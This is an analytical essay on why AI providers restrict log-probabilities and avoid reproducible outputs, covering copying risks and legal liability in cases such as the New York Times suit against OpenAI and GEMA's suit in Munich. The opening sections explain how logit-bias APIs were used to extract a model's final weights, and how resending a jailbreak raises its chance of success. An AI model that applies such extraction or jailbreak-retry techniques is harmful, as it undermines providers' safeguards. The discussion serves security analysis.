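Another security reason for providers to withhold information is to make their models harder to copy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that it had found large-scale attempts to distill Claude. It responded with visible fallback, but other providers have also restricted log-probabilities.

Log-probabilities are useful for copying a model because they contain much more information than text. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a prompt 73% of the time. A rival who sees only the text would need to send the prompt about 7,600 times to estimate that figure to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. If the API returns log-probabilities, one request is enough.

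They can also reveal part of the model itself. In its last step, a typical model multiplies a list of internal numbers, $h$, by a table of weights, $W$, to get a score for every token:

$$y = Wh$$

The list $y$ might contain 100,000 scores while $h$ contains only a few thousand numbers, so the scores can't vary independently. If $h$ had just two numbers, every possible list of scores would be a weighted sum of the same two lists. An outsider who collects enough complete lists can work out how many numbers $h$ contains and recover $W$ except for an unknown change of coordinates.

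APIs usually returned scores for only a few leading tokens, but some also let customers raise the score of any token they chose. Adding 20 points would bring almost any token into the returned list, and the customer could then subtract them to learn the token's original score relative to the others. A customer could reconstruct the full list of scores by repeating this for every token. Researchers demonstrated such attacks in 2024, before the restrictions on raising scores that Cai and colleagues describe.

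The last table of weights is a small part of a model, not enough to run a copy. But the attack was real, and the timing of the restrictions fits a security motive better than a wish to avoid audits. Still, customers who wanted to check for quantization or model substitution also lost useful evidence.

Determinism adds much less to the risk of copying. A rival training on a model's answers wants many different examples and learns nothing from getting the same text twice. Rounding differences are also a weak defense, because a rival can average them out. Exposing the seed is riskier, as it is with Token-DiFR, but a provider could keep the seed secret and let only trusted auditors replay requests.

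Determinism could help or hinder people who attack safeguards. If outputs vary and a jailbreak works 5% of the time, an attacker who sends it 59 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. If outputs are deterministic, the same prompt either always works or always fails. Attackers could share a working prompt with confidence, but they would have to rewrite a failed one instead of resending it.

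Concealing the limits on Fable 5 is unlikely to be why Anthropic doesn't offer reproducible outputs. Claude's answers varied long before Fable 5, and Anthropic did not make them repeatable when it gave up the hidden limits. Varying outputs do make hidden limits harder to detect. If answers always repeated exactly, customers who replayed old requests could notice when a provider began weakening some answers.

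## Liability and the use of replayed outputs as evidence

Providers may have a legal motive for leaving outputs variable, because customers who could replay old requests might use the results as evidence in court. If replay makes harm easier to prove, and easier proof raises the damages a provider can expect to pay, the provider benefits when nobody can replay its outputs, unless other factors outweigh this.

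Claimants have rarely needed to replay a model's output, because they can save the original. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice its website's chatbot gave about bereavement fares. The customer had kept a screenshot, so nobody had to reproduce the chatbot's answer.

### How The New York Times obtained its examples

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. Exhibit J of its complaint showed ChatGPT outputs that copied the articles.

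In February 2024 OpenAI accused The New York Times of having "paid someone to hack" its products. OpenAI's motion to dismiss the newspaper's suit, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), described tens of thousands of attempts, deceptive prompts and a bug that OpenAI had promised to address. The Times replied that it could get memorized stories from GPT-4 by entering only the first few words or sentences of an article, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

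Both accounts could be true, because a simple prompt may still need many attempts. Suppose the model gives each correct token of an article the same probability, $r$. The chance that one attempt reproduces a passage of 200 tokens is

$$r^{200}$$

Let $r$ be the probability that the model produces each matching token, given the ones before it. If $r$ is 99.9%, the chance of reproducing a 200-token passage from an article is 82%. If $r$ is 95%, the chance is about one in 28,500. Even that rate would be strong evidence of memorization, since a model that had never learned the article would almost certainly never produce 200 matching tokens, but ordinary users would hardly ever see the passage.

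Variable outputs give a provider little protection from a determined plaintiff, who can keep trying and save the outputs that help its case. Replaying one request with its original seed would have confirmed that the model could produce the passage, but it would not have settled the New York Times's dispute with OpenAI, which objected that the model rarely did so. To measure how often it did, an expert would need the Times's prompts and would have to run each one with many seeds.

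In March 2026, OpenAI sought the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and permission to question the consultant who had worked on it, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

### Stored conversations

The court has spent much more time on ChatGPT's stored conversations. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the news publishers' request to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. Wang asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize chats users wanted deleted, and OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would preserve those chats without a court order. *Order* (Wang, 2025), dated May 13, required OpenAI to keep every output log it would otherwise delete. OpenAI writes in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it fought this demand and restored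 users' control over their chats.

The parties next disputed which conversations the publishers could see. OpenAI kept tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The publishers asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with personal details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. In a November letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) described finding these conversations by n-gram matching, which looks for short runs of words that two texts share.

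Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Conversations that copied nothing could still be relevant to OpenAI's defense of fair use, a US rule that permits some copying without a license. National Law Review adds that when one side controls the search tool, the other may be unable to check that the results are complete. Replay would raise the same problem, because a court would have to trust OpenAI to run its own model or appoint someone to supervise the run.

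In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, which Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe as recently discovered. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the conversations dated from before OpenAI added a filter to block regurgitation, the reproduction of protected text. Sending the same prompts to ChatGPT in 2026 would not have shown what those users received, because the filter could have blocked the answer. A faithful replay would have required the old model and serving system, as well as the users' prompts, which are in the logs anyway.

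The logs have also helped OpenAI. In October 2026, it told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample of 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That rate, about one in 830,000, supports OpenAI's argument that regurgitation is rare. The publishers could reply that the same rate across 20 billion conversations would mean about 24,000 reproductions.

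Neither side could have calculated this rate by replaying prompts it chose itself, because the rate depends on what people actually ask. Sag (2026) argues that courts should judge outputs under realistic conditions in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports the fair use defense. If the judge agrees, stored conversations will count for more than examples a plaintiff worked hard to obtain.

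In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT logs. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they also accused it of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its outputs and training data for their work. These accusations come from OpenAI's opponents in the lawsuit. OpenAI had earlier denied a separate claim that it destroyed data.

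US rules on lost evidence give the liability argument some support. A company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the court may presume they were unfavorable to the company. But the rules don't require it to build a system that can replay outputs. A provider that wanted to leave less evidence would therefore take less legal risk by never offering replay than by deleting logs. It would gain little, though, if it still kept tens of billions of conversations.

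*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that on November 2, 2026, OpenAI and the publishers suing it were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide issues without a trial. The publishers claim that 10.8 million works were infringed. US law normally sets minimum statutory damages of $750 for each infringed work, so the total could exceed $8 billion if the court accepted every one. OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the articles and whether the publishers can claim damages for each article.

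Most of this legal risk comes from training, the only subject of the publishers' summary-judgment motion. Training was also at issue when Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books, a settlement mentioned in ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). A provider can't reduce its liability for copying works into its training data by making its outputs harder to replay.

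### Song lyrics in Munich

A German court has used outputs as evidence of what a model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA had used simple prompts to get ChatGPT to return much of the text. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that users are responsible for the outputs they request.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. The court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that texts of such length and complexity could not match by chance, so the model must have memorized them. It treated memorization itself as copying. It also held OpenAI responsible for the answers because the prompts had been so simple. The case was still under appeal at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de.

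The same court used similar reasoning in July 2026, when it ruled against the AI music company Suno. Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026) explains that a central question was whether the AI stored the songs. The court decided that it did, because people could get the originals back out. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which loses some of the original sound but still contains the song. That ruling wasn't final either, and a UK court had taken the opposite view in Getty's case against the image company Stability AI.

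GEMA could make its case without a seed or deterministic kernels because random variation gives a provider little protection when its model has memorized a text. Such a model gives each next word a high probability, so someone who asks for the same lyrics twice will usually get much the same text, even if the model's other answers vary widely.

### Product liability in the EU

Other kinds of harm are harder to prove than copied lyrics, because the claimant has to link a particular output to an injury. In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 will make this easier for products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The directive updates rules from 1985, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains.

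The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the provider's server, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable in the same way.

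Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a business that lost sales because an API model changed could not use it.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a family's photos when they asked it only to remove duplicates. If the family's claim is plausible, the court can order the seller to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as logs. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The seller can also ask for evidence from the family. The court then presumes some of what the family would otherwise have to prove if any of these conditions applies:

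| Condition | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The seller fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the product is so complex, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

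The seller can rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rule doesn't seem to penalize a seller just for being unable to replay an answer, since it covers only evidence that the seller has. The rule on excessive difficulty is a bigger risk, because if the family showed that a defect was likely, the seller would have to prove otherwise. A complete log or a reliable replay might show that the family had told the agent to delete the whole folder. Without either, the seller might be unable to rebut the presumption of a defect.

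The developer of the model behind the agent has more mixed incentives. The family could also sue the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. The seller might then blame the model, while the developer blamed the seller's instructions. Replaying the exchange on the same model with corrected instructions could help show which was at fault. The liability argument is probably strongest here, because a developer that suspected its own model might prefer that nobody could run this test.

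The directive also makes companies responsible for their updates. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defense if the defect came from a software update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A provider that hosts its own model controls every update to it. If a bad update caused harm, the provider would need to know which version answered the claimant's request, even if it never told customers about the change.

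Models on sale by December 9, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, generally remain under the old rules. But the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, so a large enough update could bring an older model under the new rules.

Claimants normally have up to ten years after a product goes on the market to bring a case. Keeping old chips and software for that long would be expensive. Logs would be much cheaper to keep, though privacy law may require a provider to delete some of them.

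It is unclear how courts will treat bad advice from a chatbot. The directive's introduction states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's top court ruled under the old directive that a newspaper containing a harmful health tip was not a defective product. A chatbot provider could argue that a wrong answer is likewise information, while an injured user could argue that the software that produced it was defective.

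The EU has no equivalent law for other harm caused by AI. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in such cases. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split in October 2026 over reviving such rules.

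### Contracts with business customers

Most API customers are businesses, so they depend mainly on their contracts. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms offer the service "as is" and do not promise accurate or error-free outputs. OpenAI's 2023 business terms contain a similar disclaimer but also promise that the service will match its documentation in all material respects.

OpenAI's documentation describes a snapshot's behavior as consistent. A customer whose snapshot had changed could cite that description to argue that OpenAI had broken the contract, but would have to prove the change without any stated limit on normal variation.

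Both sets of terms generally cap damages at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A company that spent $100,000 on the API in that period and lost $5 million because of a faulty model could usually recover no more than $100,000. For business customers, this weakens the second premise of the liability argument, since even perfect proof would not raise the award above the cap.

Service-level agreements usually promise availability and sometimes speed. OpenAI's Scale Tier, introduced in 2024, promised 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A server that quickly returned a much worse answer than the day before would still count as available under such a promise.

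### Consumer protection and deceptive claims

EU consumers have stronger rights when a service changes. Directive 2019/770 covers subscriptions such as ChatGPT Plus, though generally not API access for businesses. If a company makes changes beyond those needed to keep the service as the contract describes it, the contract must allow the change and give a valid reason, the consumer must not pay extra, and the company must explain the change clearly.

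If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the provider must give reasonable notice and the consumer can cancel within 30 days. The provider can avoid these cancellations by letting consumers keep the old version at no extra cost, so the directive gives providers a reason to keep old models available.

If a fault appears during a subscription, the company generally has to prove that the service matched the contract. Good records of which model and settings it used would make this easier, so being unable to reconstruct its own answers doesn't help the company here.

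The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to their choice, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53%. Testers could measure its accuracy by counting its mistakes across many texts, without needing it to repeat any particular answer.

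A provider that billed for one model and secretly served a cheaper one could face a similar case. A promise about motives, such as Anthropic's promise that it never reduces quality because of demand, is harder to disprove.

No court appears to have ruled on a claim that a provider secretly downgraded a language model. The closest comparable case is probably the one over Apple's slowing of older iPhones. In December 2017, a benchmarking company published speed results for the same iPhone models running different versions of iOS. Apple then confirmed that it had limited some phones' performance to prevent sudden shutdowns. In 2020, it agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle a US class action, without admitting wrongdoing.

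The iPhone case supports the first premise, because repeatable tests helped to expose the practice.

### When replay would help the provider

Providers also face false accusations, which a replay could help them refute. If $h$ is the number of genuine claims, $f$ the number of false ones and $D$ the average award, the damages a provider can expect to pay are

$$D(hp + fq)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a genuine claim succeeds, and $q$ is the chance that a false one does. Reliable replay should raise $p$ and lower $q$.

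Suppose a provider faces ten genuine claims, and replay raises their success rate from 50% to 80% while lowering the success rate of false claims from 5% to 1%. If there are also 20 false claims, replay increases the number of successful claims from 6 to about 8. If there are 200, it reduces the number from 15 to 10. The provider would pay less with replay if it faced more than 75 false claims. These rates are illustrative, since no provider has published real ones, but the example shows that better proof does not always increase what a provider pays.

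A provider could get much of this protection more cheaply by attaching a digital signature to each answer. The signature is a code that only the provider can create but anyone can check. A customer could not then pass off an invented answer as signed, and the provider could not plausibly deny a real one. Unlike replay, a signature would not require the provider to keep the old model running.

### Whether liability has influenced a decision

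No public document appears to show that a provider avoided deterministic outputs because it feared lawsuits. The litigation could still produce one. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal, Bloomberg Law reported. But courts keep many documents secret, including the full version of OpenAI's October brief, so the lack of a public one is weak evidence that liability played no part.

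OpenAI's conduct fits the liability argument poorly. It introduced the seed parameter in November 2023, a month before the Times sued, and kept offering it during the first part of the case. It also added a filter to block copied articles, which addresses the risk more directly because it prevents some of the infringement. Making outputs impossible to replay offers little protection against anyone who saves the text.
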